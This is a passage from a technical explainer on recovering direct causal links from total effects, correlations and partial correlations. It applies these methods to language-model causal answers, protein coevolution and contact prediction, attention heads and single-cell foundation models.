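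Take the version of the numerical chain with the shortcut. The slope of X3 on X2 alone is 0.74, which is too high because X1 affects both. Adjusting for X1 gives the correct effect:

(0.74 − 0.7 × 0.8) / (1 − 0.8²) = 0.18 / 0.36 = 0.5.

Nothing precedes X1, so its slope of 0.7 needs no adjustment and equals its total effect. In the pure chain, the same order and steps give 0.5 and 0.4, which are also correct. The researcher doesn't need to know whether the shortcut exists, and can't tell from the total effect of X1.

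If the order wrongly placed lung damage before smoking, the researcher would adjust for lung damage when estimating the effect of smoking and get 0.3 instead of 0.7. Vashishtha and colleagues prove that adjusting for all the preceding variables works for every pair if and only if the order has no backward arrows. Even with a correct order, adjusting for the listed variables would not remove the influence of a hidden shared cause, such as an unmeasured gene that made people both more likely to smoke and more prone to breathlessness.

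The direct links can't be identified from an order alone. Drawing an arrow from each variable to every later one and then applying transitive reduction always gives a single line through the whole list. In the cancer example, that line might include an arrow from pollution to smoking, although neither affects the other, because one has to come first in the order.

Measurements can show which causes in the order are direct. The PC algorithm, a standard method for finding causal graphs from data, removes the link between two variables if holding some of the others constant makes them independent. In the chain from smoking to breathlessness, it removes the link between the two ends. It can't determine which way the remaining links point, because the reversed chain would produce the same independences, but the researcher can get their directions from the order.

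Vashishtha and colleagues combined language models' orders with PC in this way, and also gave the orders to another algorithm, CaMML, as prior information. With 10,000 cases on newborn heart disease, the average number of backward arrows fell from 6 to 5 for PC and from 2.8 to 1 for CaMML. With only 250 cases, it fell from 5.75 to 4 for PC but rose from 3 to about 3.5 for CaMML.

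## Solving for direct effects from the full table of total effects

A researcher can detect a shortcut from the sizes of the effects, but not from yes/no answers. In the numerical chain, the total effect of smoking on breathlessness is 0.4 without the shortcut and 0.7 with it. The route through lung damage accounts for 0.4 in both cases, so the other 0.3 must be direct. In a linear system without loops, such subtraction gives every direct effect if the researcher has the exact total effect for every pair of variables.

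### Inverting the table

Let Γ be the table of direct effects, with a column for each cause and a row for each effect, and let A be the matching table of total effects. The diagonal entries of A are 1, because raising a variable by one unit changes that variable by one unit. For the numerical chain, A is:

| | Effect of X1 | Effect of X2 | Effect of X3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| on X1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| on X2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
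| on X3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1 |

An effect can travel along one arrow or several. Γ holds the effects that travel along one arrow, Γ² (Γ multiplied by itself) adds up all the routes with two arrows, and so on. Therefore

A = I + Γ + Γ² + Γ³ + … = (I − Γ)⁻¹

The sum stops after a few terms, because a graph without loops has a longest route. Solving for Γ gives

Γ = I − A⁻¹

For X1 and X3, the direct effect is 0.4 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0, so there is no direct link. In a larger graph, the direct effect of X on Y is the total effect minus one term for each variable that could lie between them. Each term is X's total effect on that variable multiplied by the variable's direct effect on Y.

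The formula also works when the direct and indirect effects cancel. In the earlier example, where the total effect was 0, it gives the correct direct effect, 0 − 0.8 × 0.5 = −0.4.

### One wrong entry creates false links

Suppose a researcher misreads the total effect of X1 on X3 as 0.5. The formula then gives a direct effect of 0.5 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.1, even though X1 has no direct effect on X3.

Errors in the effects between neighbouring variables spread further. In the chain X1 → X2 → X3 → X4 with coefficients of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, suppose the researcher records the effect of X2 on X3 as 1.0 instead of 0.9 and records every other effect correctly. The inversion produces three false links: −0.09 from X1 to X3, −0.03 from X2 to X4, and 0.027 from X1 to X4. In general, an error in the effect of X on Y also distorts the links from X's parents to Y, from X to Y's children, and from X's parents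 to Y's children.

Measured effects always contain some error, so almost no entry of Γ will be exactly zero. The researcher needs to know how large the errors are before dismissing an entry of 0.1 as noise, because a real direct link can be that weak.

### Any table fits some model

An error in the table doesn't produce a contradiction. Jahn and Janzing prove that every complete table of total effects without loops, right or wrong, corresponds to exactly one linear model of all the variables. That model also fits the observed correlations perfectly, because they allow the random disturbances to be correlated. In the model, any correlation that the arrows don't fully explain is partly due to confounding, meaning hidden causes that act on both variables. A table that has 0.5 in place of 0.4 therefore yields a consistent model with a false link of 0.1 and some confounding that doesn't exist.

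Jahn and Janzing look instead at how plausible the model is. They postulate that a model of all the variables should need no more hidden confounding than the separate models of each pair. In the numerical chain with the shortcut, for example, X2 and X3 have a correlation of 0.74, but X2's effect on X3 is only 0.5, so a model of just those two variables leaves 0.24 unexplained. The joint model includes X1, which affects both and accounts for the remaining 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24.

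The compatibility score measures this difference. For each pair, we square the part of the correlation that the two-variable model leaves unexplained and subtract the square of the part that the joint model leaves unexplained. The score is the sum of these differences over all pairs. The correct table for the shortcut version has a score of 0.24² = 0.0576. A negative score is evidence against the table, but a positive score is inconclusive.

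In the paper's example of a bad table, each pair of three variables has a correlation of 0.5, and the table lists all three total effects as 0.5. Taken alone, each value fully explains its pair's correlation. But the inversion gives X1 a direct effect of 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 on X3, which makes X1 a shared cause of X2 and X3. The joint model then predicts a correlation between X2 and X3 of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625. The actual correlation is 0.5, so hidden confounding has to contribute −0.125, and the score is −(0.125)², or about −0.016.

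The misreading in the pure chain also lowers the score. Replacing 0.4 with 0.5 takes it from 0 to −0.0064, because the false link makes X1 a shared cause of X2 and X3, so the joint model overpredicts their correlation by 0.08.

Copying the correlations into the table can never give a positive score, because each pair's own model then leaves nothing unexplained and the joint model can at best do equally well. In a pure chain without hidden causes, copying is the right answer and scores 0.

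### Testing the score

Jahn and Janzing prove that correct tables have a positive score on average if the direct coefficients are random, independent of one another and of the hidden confounding, and equally likely to be positive or negative. The last condition may not hold for subjects such as economic development, where most effects plausibly have the same sign.

They also tested the score on simulated systems, typically with 10 observed variables and 3 hidden ones. For each setting, they generated 50 systems and added random errors to the correct total effects 20 times. Most correct tables scored above zero, and the share of tables scoring above zero fell steadily as the errors grew. The score worked better with more variables and more arrows, since both create more shared causes for the joint model to explain. Fewer than 100 observations were enough to get the sign of the score right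 in over 90% of cases.

Jahn and Janzing then applied the score to ten language models, using data from 179 countries on seven variables: population density, literacy, income, access to sanitation, smoking, happiness and life expectancy. They gave each model the correlations and a description of each variable. The model then chose a causal order and estimated the total effect for each of the 21 pairs. They averaged the scores over 15 runs.

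Many of the models had negative average scores, although more capable models tended to score higher. Random numbers with the same spread as the models' answers had a positive average, so a positive score is easy to get. The negative scores may have occurred because the models stayed close to the correlations in the prompt, which can never produce a score above zero.

### A version for yes/no answers

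When the answers contain no numbers, Jahn and Janzing score how inconsistent they are. A complete list of answers states, for every pair of variables, whether one affects the other, in which direction, and whether there is confounding. The incompatibility score is the smallest number of statements one would have to add or delete to make the list consistent.

Consistency here has three conditions: no loops, an arrow wherever a path of arrows exists, and confounding wherever the other statements imply a shared cause. The third condition seems too strict for a pure chain. A correct list includes effects of smoking on both lung damage and breathlessness, so smoking looks like a shared cause and the condition requires the two to be confounded. They aren't, because smoking affects breathlessness only through lung damage, so the correct list scores 1 instead of 0.

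Finding the exact score is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every large list. Jahn and Janzing use an approximation that can overestimate the score but never underestimates it. In their simulations, the approximate score rose with the number of errors they inserted. It was close to that number in small or sparse graphs and too high in large, dense ones. Jahn and Janzing attribute the excess to the approximation, but the third condition may also contribute.

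They asked the same ten language models for yes/no answers about the seven country variables, ten times each. Only one list scored 0, and it linked every pair. Such a list automatically satisfies the second and third conditions but is uninformative. Among lists with at most two-thirds of the possible links, the lowest score was 4, from a Claude Opus model's list with 11 arrows and 14 claims of confounding. The prompt's wording may have added to the contradictions, because the models were told to report confounding only when it explained most of a correlation, whereas the score requires them to report any confounding that the arrows imply.

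### Using correlations instead of effects

Most researchers have correlations rather than a table of total effects. Feizi, Marbach and colleagues (2013), in *Network deconvolution as a general method to distinguish direct dependencies in networks*, proposed a similar calculation for that case. If G_obs is the table of observed associations with zeros on the diagonal, the direct links are

G_dir = G_obs (I + G_obs)⁻¹

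This is the earlier formula in different notation, since replacing G_obs with A − I gives I − A⁻¹. It assumes that the association between two variables is the sum of the contributions from every route between them, and that each route's contribution is the product of the strengths of its links. It also assumes that the direct links are weak enough for this sum to converge, which requires every eigenvalue of G_dir (the factor by which the matrix scales certain vectors) to be smaller than 1 in absolute value. Correlations often violate this condition, so the method first multiplies them all by a factor calculated from the eigenvalues of G_obs.

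The numerical chain shows the effect of scaling. Its correlations violate the condition, and halving them is enough to meet it.

| Pair | Correlation | Deconvolved without scaling | Deconvolved after halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1, X2 | 0.8 | 2.22 | 0.45 |
| X2, X3 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| X1, X3 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.13 |

Without scaling, the calculation removes the relayed link completely but gets the strengths of the direct links wrong. With scaling, it only weakens the relayed link, from 80% to 59% of the strength of the weaker direct link. The output is therefore more useful for ranking links than for measuring direct effects.

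The bigger problem is that correlations have no direction. Suppose X and Z are independent causes of Y, each with a coefficient of 0.5. *Network Deconvolution* (Gerritse, 2018) shows that the method produces a false link between X and Z in such cases, and its formula without scaling gives −0.5 here. The method treats X–Y–Z as a route from X to Z, although both arrows point to Y. To match the observed correlation of zero, it adds a negative direct link that cancels the effect of this false route. A table of total effects avoids this mistake because it shows that Y affects neither X nor Z.

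### The dispute over network deconvolution

Seven Bridges' *Lior Pachter, biological networks, and the future of science* describes a series of blog posts criticizing the method. In them, Pachter and his student Nicolas Bray alleged that the results were not reproducible, that the mathematics differed from what Feizi and colleagues had claimed and was less general, and that someone had changed a supplementary figure without saying so.

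*Corrigendum* (Feizi, Marbach and colleagues, 2015) later replaced six of the published performance figures. The original figures came from scaling by the largest eigenvalue of the observed network, but the supplement specified the largest eigenvalue of the direct network. Most of the corrected figures were better. The advantage over other methods for finding links between genes rose from 22–75% to 25–87%, while a correlation with the strength of scientific collaborations fell from 0.76 to 0.74. The conclusions did not change, but the correction supports part of the complaint about reproducibility, because a reader who followed the supplement would not have obtained the original numbers.

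*Graph reconstruction using covariance-based methods* shows that in a chain of four variables, some scaling factors make the method delete one of the direct links and keep all the indirect ones. In the three-variable chain above, this error would require a factor of at least 1.56, but the eigenvalue rule never allows more than about 0.62, so whether the error can occur depends on the network.

Gerritse's analysis helps explain why the method often works anyway. Without scaling, the method is equivalent to inverting the correlation matrix, a standard way of holding all the other variables fixed. In her simulations, scaling made the method more accurate than this inversion, especially in dense networks. She found that scaling acts like an allowance for measurement error, pulling estimates towards zero. On real co-authorship data, however, all the methods she compared performed similarly.

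*Combining Mendelian randomization and network deconvolution for inference of causal networks* applies the formula to estimates of total causal effects, which suit it better. The estimates come from Mendelian randomisation, which uses inherited genetic differences as a natural experiment to estimate how one trait affects another, in each direction. They still contain errors, and they are incomplete when there is feedback between traits. If two traits affect each other, each also affects itself through the other, so its diagonal entry in the table is no longer zero, and the genetic estimates don't supply that entry.

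### Asking a language model for the direct coefficients

If a language model has learned the direct effects, a researcher could ask it for them. In *Linear-LLM-SCM*, Yamaoka, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) tested this with seven published graphs of 4 to 13 variables, on subjects from household spending to earthquakes. For each variable, they told the model its direct causes, the units and the permitted ranges, and asked for a linear equation. They then compared the equation's coefficients with published ones, most of which other researchers had fitted to data. The test measures only whether a model knows the strengths of direct links, because the prompt already identifies the links.

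Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4 and two Llama models were each run 25 times on each graph. One measure was the number of variables whose direct causes the model ranked correctly by effect. In a graph about muscle wasting, only two variables have more than one direct cause, one with two and the other with three. Random guessing would get an average of 1/2 + 1/6 = 0.67 rankings right out of two. Gemini averaged 1.00, GPT-5.4 0.64, Llama-3.3-70B 0.44 and Llama-3.1-8B 0. On a small graph about food security, GPT-5.4 got a ranking right in 24 of the 25 runs, while neither Llama model got one right in any run.

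The answers were also unstable. The three larger models gave different coefficients from run to run, even with the randomness setting at zero. GPT-5.4's average distance from the published coefficients was 17.0 when the muscle-wasting graph used micromolar units and 8.1 when it used nanomolar. This change should not affect the coefficients, because every variable in the graph uses the same unit.

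Another test added one false arrow to the household-spending graph. A model that had learned the direct effects could give this arrow a coefficient of zero. Gemini's error in the relative sizes of the coefficients rose from 1.00 to between 1.24 and 1.99, depending on the arrow, while GPT-5.4's fell from 1.96 to between 0.90 and 1.74. These scores combine all the coefficients, so they don't show what coefficient either model gave the false arrow.

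Yamaoka and colleagues also told three of the models which arrows connect a variable's direct causes. A model could use this information to avoid giving a total effect when asked for a direct one, but in most cases the results got worse. A stricter check would be to ask the same model for its table of total effects and its table of direct coefficients, and see whether inverting the first gives the second.

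### Which probes can supply the table

The inversion gives the correct direct effects only under these conditions:

- The table covers every pair of variables on the list.
- The entries are effects of interventions, in consistent units, and not correlations or classifier scores.
- The system is linear, so a single number describes each effect.
- The list includes every intermediary that matters to the researcher.

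Most pairwise probes fail at least one of them.

| Probe | Can its scores go into the table? |
|---|---|
| Correlation | Only if the direction is known and no shared cause adds to it |
| Linear-probe score | No, it shows how confidently a classifier predicts a link |
| Attention weight | No, it shows how much one token draws on another at one point |
| Yes/no answer | No, it has no size |
| Numerical answer from a language model | Yes in form, but the numbers are unreliable |
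| Ablation | Only after conversion to an effect per unit of change, and only if the effects are linear |
| Sensitivity | Yes, for small changes around one input |

Ablation supplies only part of the table of total effects, because the usual experiment records only the model's final output. Ablating ten components one at a time gives 10 numbers, but the table for those components and the output has 55 pairs. To fill in the rest, the researcher would also have to record how each component responds when an earlier one changes. If a change is large, the network's response can stop being proportional to it, and subtracting the indirect effects then leaves a mix of direct and nonlinear effects.

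This method suits sensitivities best. Most networks respond almost linearly to a small enough change around a given input. A researcher with access to the activations can calculate how each chosen number inside the network responds to every earlier one, with everything in between free to change. Inverting the table of these total sensitivities gives the direct sensitivities among the chosen numbers for that input, which may differ for another input. Attribution graphs, which map influence between parts of a network, work in the other direction, adding up direct influences to get total ones.

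## Holding all other variables fixed

Filling in a table of total effects requires intervening on every variable. With observations alone, a researcher can instead compare cases that match on everything except the two variables of interest. To check whether smoking affects breathlessness directly, the researcher compares smokers and non-smokers with equally damaged lungs. If smoking acts only through lung damage, the two groups will be equally breathless.

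### Partial correlation

Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, among cases with the same value of the third, knowing one doesn't help to predict the other. *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction* (Rohekar, Gurwicz and colleagues, 2025) defines the causal Markov condition to mean that once all of a variable's direct causes are fixed, the variable is independent of everything except its own effects. Conversely, under faithfulness, if fixing some of the other variables makes two variables independent, no arrow joins them in the causal graph.

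In a linear system, the partial correlation measures the association that remains. For X1 and X3 with X2 fixed, it is

(r13 − r12 · r23) / √((1 − r12²)(1 − r23²))

where r13 is the correlation between X1 and X3, and so on. The numerator removes the part of the correlation that X2 accounts for, and the denominator rescales the rest to lie between −1 and 1. In the numerical chain, this gives

(0.4 − 0.8 × 0.5) / √(0.36 × 0.75) = 0.

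With the shortcut edge of 0.3 from X1 to X3, the three correlations become 0.7, 0.8 and 0.74, and the partial correlation is 0.27. So the test detects a shortcut that transitive reduction would delete.

### One inversion for every pair

If the variables are normally distributed, a single calculation covers every pair. The covariance matrix lists how strongly each pair of variables varies together, and for standardised variables it contains the correlations. Let K be its inverse. The probability density of a set of values x1, x2 and so on is then proportional to

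exp(−½ Σ K_ij · x_i · x_j)

where the sum runs over all i and j. If K13 is zero, no term contains both x1 and x3. Once X2 has a fixed value, the density splits into one factor for X1 and another for X3, which is the definition of independence. The same argument works with any number of other variables. More generally, the partial correlation between two variables, with all the others fixed, is −K_ij / √(K_ii · K_jj).

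| Pair | Correlation | Entry in K | Partial correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1, X2 | 0.8 | −2.22 | 0.76 |
| X2, X3 | 0.5 | −0.67 | 0.33 |
| X1, X3 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

A zero partial correlation shows which dependency is indirect. Like the PC algorithm, it doesn't show which way the other two links point. If the variables aren't normally distributed, a zero rules out only a linear association.

### Fixing a common effect creates a link

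Holding more variables fixed isn't always safer, because it can make unrelated variables associated. In the earlier example of the gas grill, the flame needs both gas and a spark. Suppose somebody chooses at random whether to turn on the gas and, independently, whether to press the igniter. The two choices are unrelated overall, but if we look only at cases with no flame, finding the gas on means that nobody pressed the igniter.

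The numbers work the same way. In the earlier example where X and Z are independent causes of Y, with a coefficient of 0.5 each, fixing Y changes their correlation from 0 to

(0 − 0.5 × 0.5) / (1 − 0.5²) = −0.33.

In a linear system with independent disturbances, each entry of K has two parts. If i comes before j in the causal order,

K_ij = −Γ_ji / v_j + Σ_k (Γ_ki · Γ_kj) / v_k

where Γ_ji is the direct effect of i on j, and v_j is the variance of j's disturbance. The sum runs over the variables k that both i and j affect directly. A non-zero entry can therefore mean that an arrow joins the two variables, that they share an effect, or both. Someone who draws a link for every non-zero entry will join any two causes of the same effect.

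Knowing the causal order solves this problem, because the researcher can test for an arrow from i to j by fixing only the other variables that come before j. This leaves out any common effect of the two. The PC algorithm isn't given an order, so it tries fixing different sets of variables. For X and Z, it can remove the link without fixing any.

Interventions avoid this problem because setting a variable stops its usual causes from affecting it. Looking only at the occasions with no flame makes the gas and the igniter statistically dependent, but putting out the flame on every occasion does not.

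### Contacts in proteins

Biologists have used this approach on a large scale to predict the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of residues, each of which is one of 20 kinds of amino acid. The chain folds, so residues far apart along it can touch. If a mutation changes one of two touching residues, a matching mutation in the other can keep the protein working, so touching residues tend to vary together across related proteins.

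Residues that don't touch can vary together too. Cocco, Monasson and Weigt (2012), in *From principal component to direct coupling analysis of coevolution in proteins*, attribute this to correlations relayed through chains of contacts. Direct coupling analysis is a way of separating the contacts from these relayed correlations:

1. Line up the sequences of related proteins, with one protein in each row and one position in each column.
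2. Count how often each amino acid occurs in each column, and how often each combination occurs in each pair of columns.
3. Find the least constrained probability model that reproduces those counts.
4. Score each pair of positions by the strength of its coupling in the model, and predict that the highest-scoring pairs touch.

The result of the third step is called a Potts model. It gives a sequence a1, a2, …, aL a probability proportional to

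exp(Σ e_ij(a_i, a_j) + Σ h_i(a_i))

where h_i is the preference for each amino acid at position i, and e_ij is the coupling between positions i and j, summed over each pair once. As in the normal distribution, two positions with no coupling are independent once all the others are fixed. Contacts have no direction, so two of them can't meet head to head as arrows can, and if the model is right, fixing the other residues doesn't create false links.

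Fitting the model exactly would require summing over every possible sequence, and there are more than 10^65 of these even for 50 positions. Cocco and colleagues describe an approximation that estimates the couplings, up to their sign, from the inverse of the covariance matrix. This takes seconds to minutes on a desktop computer. Overfitting is a serious risk, though, because the model has 10^6 to 10^8 parameters and researchers typically have 1,000 to 100,000 proteins to fit them to.

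In *How pairwise coevolutionary models capture the collective residue variability in proteins*, Figliuzzi, Barrat-Charlaix and Weigt (2018) examined where the correlations come from. They fitted very accurate Potts models to ten large protein families and traced the strongest paths between the 100 most correlated pairs of positions in each. The direct coupling was usually the strongest single path, but on average it accounted for only about 12.5% of the pair's mutual information. The rest came through a large number of overlapping paths that each contributed little. Holding one intermediate residue fixed would therefore remove only a small part of the indirect correlation, so the method has to treat all the positions together.

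The strongest direct couplings correspond to contacts. Of the 25 strongest in each family, about 85% joined residues within 8 ångströms of each other, the usual cut-off for a contact. When Figliuzzi and colleagues added all the paths with one intermediate residue and ranked the pairs again, 85% of the top pairs were within 11 to 12 ångströms rather than 8, which is about the distance between two residues that both touch a third.

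### The categorical Jacobian

Protein language models don't need a set of related proteins as input. Researchers train them on millions of separate sequences to guess hidden residues from the visible ones, and a model such as ESM-2 can then help to predict contacts from one sequence. *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs* (Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way of extracting couplings from such a model without training it on known structures. It is called the categorical Jacobian, and each of its entries is

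J[i, a′, j, a] = score for a at j after changing residue i to a′ − score for a at j in the original sequence

The scores are logits, the numbers the model converts into probabilities. Each pair of positions gets a table with one entry for each combination of amino acids. The method subtracts averages from each table, reduces the table to one number for the overall size of its entries, and then corrects for positions that respond strongly to everything.

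If we applied the calculation to a Potts model, it would return the couplings. In a Potts model, the log-probability of amino acid a at position j, given the rest of the sequence, is

h_j(a) + Σ_k e_kj(a_k, a) + a constant that is the same for every a

Changing residue i from b to a′ changes only one term of the sum, so the score for a at residue j changes by e_ij(a′, a) − e_ij(b, a). Subtracting averages removes the dependence on b. Any influence of i on j through another residue k can't appear, because k is held fixed.

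A language model should give approximately the same result if it has learned how likely each amino acid is at each position given all the others, and if residues interact mainly in pairs. But the experimenter holds only the rest of the input fixed, not the network's activations. Changing residue i can change the activations at position k, which can then affect those at j. In a perfectly trained model, this indirect path would have no net effect on the output unless i and j were coupled, but in an imperfect one it could have some effect.

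Applied to the 650-million-parameter version of ESM-2, the method got 80% of its top predictions right on Zhang and colleagues' own benchmark of 1,431 protein chains, compared with 61% for an inverse-covariance method. However, *Detecting and quantifying overparametrization in RNA language models with REDIAL* reports that the categorical Jacobian is noisy on models trained on RNA.

### Reading contacts from a few attention heads

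The categorical Jacobian is slow because the model has to run 19L + 1 times to test 19 replacements at each of L positions. Thorstenson (2026), in *Protein contacts are already in the attention*, found a much faster method that needs only one run for each new protein. He ranked the attention heads by how well their weights matched the known contacts of 10 proteins, then averaged the weights of the top 10.

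The main test used 29 proteins that had no close relative in a large sequence database and whose structures became public after ESM-2's training data was collected. Thorstenson scored each method by the share of its L/2 strongest predictions that were real contacts, counting only pairs of residues at least 24 positions apart.

| Method, on ESM-2 with 650 million parameters | Correct predictions |
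|---|---|
| Average of 10 attention heads | 45.9% |
| Best single head | 39.6% |
| Categorical Jacobian | 36.9% |

The average of 10 heads also beat the Jacobian in three other models, by 5.9 to 9.4 percentage points. Those tests used the same 29 proteins, so they aren't independent confirmations.

Both methods did much better on a sample of 200 proteins from the older benchmark, where the Jacobian got 73.3% right by the same measure. The drop of 30 to 36 points may be partly because the new proteins are harder, so Thorstenson treats the drop as an upper limit on how much of the earlier success came from overlap with the training data. Neither method worked on two models that process sequences only from left to right.

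This result shows that attention can pick out direct contacts, but it depended partly on labelled proteins, which Thorstenson used to choose the heads. A head that tracked relayed correlations would have scored badly and been left out. A researcher without known contacts to compare with couldn't have made that selection.

### Do protein models compute couplings?

A model could predict contacts well by separating direct from relayed correlations, as a Potts model does, or by learning which amino acids tend to occur in which kinds of structure. In *Protein Language Models Fail To Capture Contact Predictions Under Invariant Relabeling*, Batra and Keluskar (2026) tested for the difference by renaming the amino acids consistently across all sequences, for example by writing every lysine as a tryptophan and every tryptophan as something else.

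The renaming changes the letters but preserves all the statistical relations between positions. Batra and Keluskar prove that a Potts model fitted to the renamed sequences gives the same contacts as before, and so does the inverse-covariance method. They then compared each language model's L/2 strongest predictions before and after the renaming. In the table, 1 means all the predictions stayed the same. "Similar" means they swapped letters only within groups of chemically similar amino acids, which changed 15 of the 20 letters.

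| Model | Random renaming | Similar amino acids |
|---|---|---|
| ESM-2, 650 million parameters | 0.015 | 0.655 |
| MSA Transformer | 0.147 | 0.536 |
| AMPLIFY | 0.056 | 0.414 |
| Inverse covariance | 1 | 1 |

MSA Transformer is the closest match to the older methods, because its input is a set of related proteins and so contains the statistics that a Potts model would use. It still lost most of its contacts. Larger models did no better under random renaming. The overlap was 0.042 for the smallest ESM-2 (8 million parameters) and 0.035 for the largest (3 billion).

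The number of altered residues doesn't explain the failure. In the protein cytochrome c, replacing amino acids with chemically similar ones changed 76 of the 104 residues and preserved about 70% of the predicted contacts. Random substitutions at the same 76 positions preserved about 1%. But in a part of protein G, even substitutions with similar amino acids preserved only 7% of the contacts.

Any model might fail on renamed proteins because they look like nothing in the training data, but this seems to explain only part of the loss of contacts. Batra and Keluskar measured how improbable the sequences were under each model, and greater improbability was associated with greater loss of contacts (a rank correlation of −0.70). But the sequences stopped becoming more improbable after about six letters had changed places, while the overlap for ESM-2 kept falling, from 0.354 with six letters to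 0.015 with all 20.

The test doesn't rule out that the models have memorised couplings. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (Parsan, Yang and Yang, 2025) attributes to Zhang and colleagues the claim that protein models store patterns of coevolving residues and look them up. Such a model would first have to recognise the type of protein from its letters, so it would fail the renaming test even if every stored coupling were correct. The results do rule out that these models work out the couplings from position statistics alone, whatever the letters. Batra and Keluskar also note that a model trained on renamed proteins might pass.

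### Attention between genes

The evidence is less encouraging for models of gene activity. scGPT and Geneformer are transformers trained on measurements from millions of individual cells, with each gene as a token. Researchers have used the attention between two genes as evidence that one regulates the other. Kendiukhov (2026) tested this inference in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, using experiments in which biologists suppressed one gene at a time and recorded which others changed.

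As in the earlier study of cancer genes, these experiments measure total effects, so an attention score could do well just by tracking ancestors. Even by this easier standard, Geneformer's attention added nothing. The table gives AUROCs for predicting which genes would respond in two types of human cell. The simple features are the mean and variance of the responding gene's activity and how often the gene went undetected.

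| Predictor | K562 cells | RPE1 cells |
|---|---|---|
| Attention between the two genes | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Correlation between the two genes | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Variance of the responding gene | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| All three simple features | 0.895 | 0.942 |
| All three simple features and attention | 0.895 | 0.942 |

In K562 cells, each simple feature alone did better than attention, with AUROCs from 0.81 to 0.88. A gene's variance is the same whichever other gene the biologists suppress, so a ranking based on it contains no information about links between genes. The ranking still does well because some genes respond to almost anything. Any pairwise score that is higher for those genes will also appear to predict effects.

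Kendiukhov checked for this by comparing responding genes with similar non-responding genes. In RPE1 cells, where attention had seemed better than correlation, attention's AUROC fell to 0.57. He concludes that attention had seemed better in those cells because it tracked the simple features more closely, not because it was a better guide to regulation. In K562 cells, disabling the 50 heads whose attention best matched a database of known regulatory links made no significant difference to the predictions, while disabling 20 random heads made them slightly worse.

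The attention patterns do carry some information. In Geneformer's later layers, they matched the database of regulatory links with an AUROC of up to 0.75. For scGPT, Kendiukhov mainly tested whether known networks could be recovered, and recovery was close to chance unless he first grouped similar cells. He acknowledges that the tests had no positive control, meaning a case with known regulatory links that the procedure could recover. Some of the failure might therefore be due to the procedure.

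### A network with known arrows

Simulated data can supply the missing ground truth. In *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026), Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues simulated 128 genes with a known table A of direct regulatory effects. For an intervention γ on one gene, the direct effects are Aγ and the total effects at steady state are −A⁻¹γ. They trained scGPT on 8 million simulated cells, attached a second network to predict the effects of interventions, and trained the combined model on cells with one perturbed gene.

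Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation instead of attention. This method works backwards through the model from a prediction, dividing the credit among the inputs. One version measured how much a gene's normal activity contributed to the predicted activity of each other gene. For comparison, they scored the same results against 999 gene networks with rearranged arrows, in which every gene kept its original number of incoming and outgoing arrows. The scores picked out direct links better than chance (p = 0.001), though only modestly, and didn't recover the links' signs or the total effects.

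In practice, a biologist would know only some of the links. To imitate this, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues took the six genes that changed most after each intervention and revealed only which of those the perturbed gene regulated directly. The scores did much better than a comparison with random targets. But they did no better on the true network than on the rearranged ones, which suggests that they identified strongly responding genes without distinguishing direct targets from the rest. The simulated measurements revealed the direct links much better than the model did, so the model had not learned some of the information in its training data.

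### From attention to conditional independence

Rohekar and colleagues derive a causal graph from attention weights instead of treating the weights as the graph. In the last attention layer of a GPT model, each token's output is a weighted sum of vectors from that token and earlier ones. In a linear causal system, each variable is a weighted sum of its own disturbance and those of its ancestors. Rohekar and colleagues match the two sums, so the attention weights correspond to total effects.

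The numerical chain illustrates the procedure. The total effects on X3 are 0.4 from X1, 0.5 from X2 and 1 from itself. Attention weights must add up to 1, so the corresponding weights would be 0.21, 0.26 and 0.53. The rest is as follows:

1. Divide each row of weights by the token's weight on itself, which restores 0.4, 0.5 and 1.
2. Multiply the resulting table M by its transpose (the same table with rows and columns swapped) to get a covariance matrix, assuming independent disturbances of equal variance.
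3. Test whether pairs of tokens are independent when others are fixed, using partial correlations, and remove the link if they are.

In the second step, the covariance is 0.4 between X1 and X3, 0.8 between X1 and X2, and 0.82 between X2 and X3, and the variance of X2 is 1.64. With X2 fixed, the covariance between X1 and X3 is 0.4 − 0.8 × 0.82 / 1.64 = 0. The link from X1 to X3 disappears, even though X3's attention weight on X1 is 0.2.

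One could also invert M, as with any table of total effects. The independence tests have the advantage of allowing for hidden common causes, though they then leave the directions of some links undecided. The method also builds the graph one token at a time in sequence order, settling the links among earlier tokens before adding a later one. It therefore never holds a common effect of two tokens fixed while testing the link between them.

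Rohekar and colleagues applied the method to two existing models, one trained on about 132,000 real games of Othello and the other on 2.9 million games of chess. The models had received only lists of moves, without the rules or the board. In Othello, an early move can make a later one legal by flipping a disc. The researchers tested the models on sequences of random legal moves, which look quite different from games people play to win. They gave each set of attention weights a confidence score, which was high when the independence tests were clear-cut.

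Both models were more likely to produce a legal next move when the score was high. In Othello, the difference in score between legal and illegal moves was statistically significant for sequences of 15 to 22 moves when the method used all the tests. With raw attention weights alone, it was significant only for sequences of 20 moves. Switching off the lowest-scoring heads also did less damage than switching off the highest-scoring ones.

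This is evidence that the independence tests extract useful information that pairs of weights don't show. It is weaker evidence that the arrows are right, because Rohekar and colleagues checked the graphs against the rules only in examples and otherwise used the confidence score. The match between attention and total effects also depends on strong assumptions. Attention weights can't be negative, so the method can't represent negative total effects. Earlier layers have already moved information between tokens, so it is doubtful that the vectors entering the last layer act like independent disturbances.

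### When fixing everything else fails

Partial correlations and perturbations both rely on the researcher having the right variables to fix. If lung damage is missing from the data, smoking and breathlessness keep their full correlation of 0.4. A poor measurement of lung damage causes a milder version of the same problem. If the measurement has a correlation of 0.9 with the real damage, fixing it leaves a partial correlation of

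(0.4 − 0.72 × 0.45) / √((1 − 0.72²)(1 − 0.45²)) = 0.12

between smoking and breathlessness, although there is no direct link. With enough data, this false link would be statistically significant. The same could happen with two residues that both touch a molecule outside the alignment, or with genes whose activity is hard to measure.

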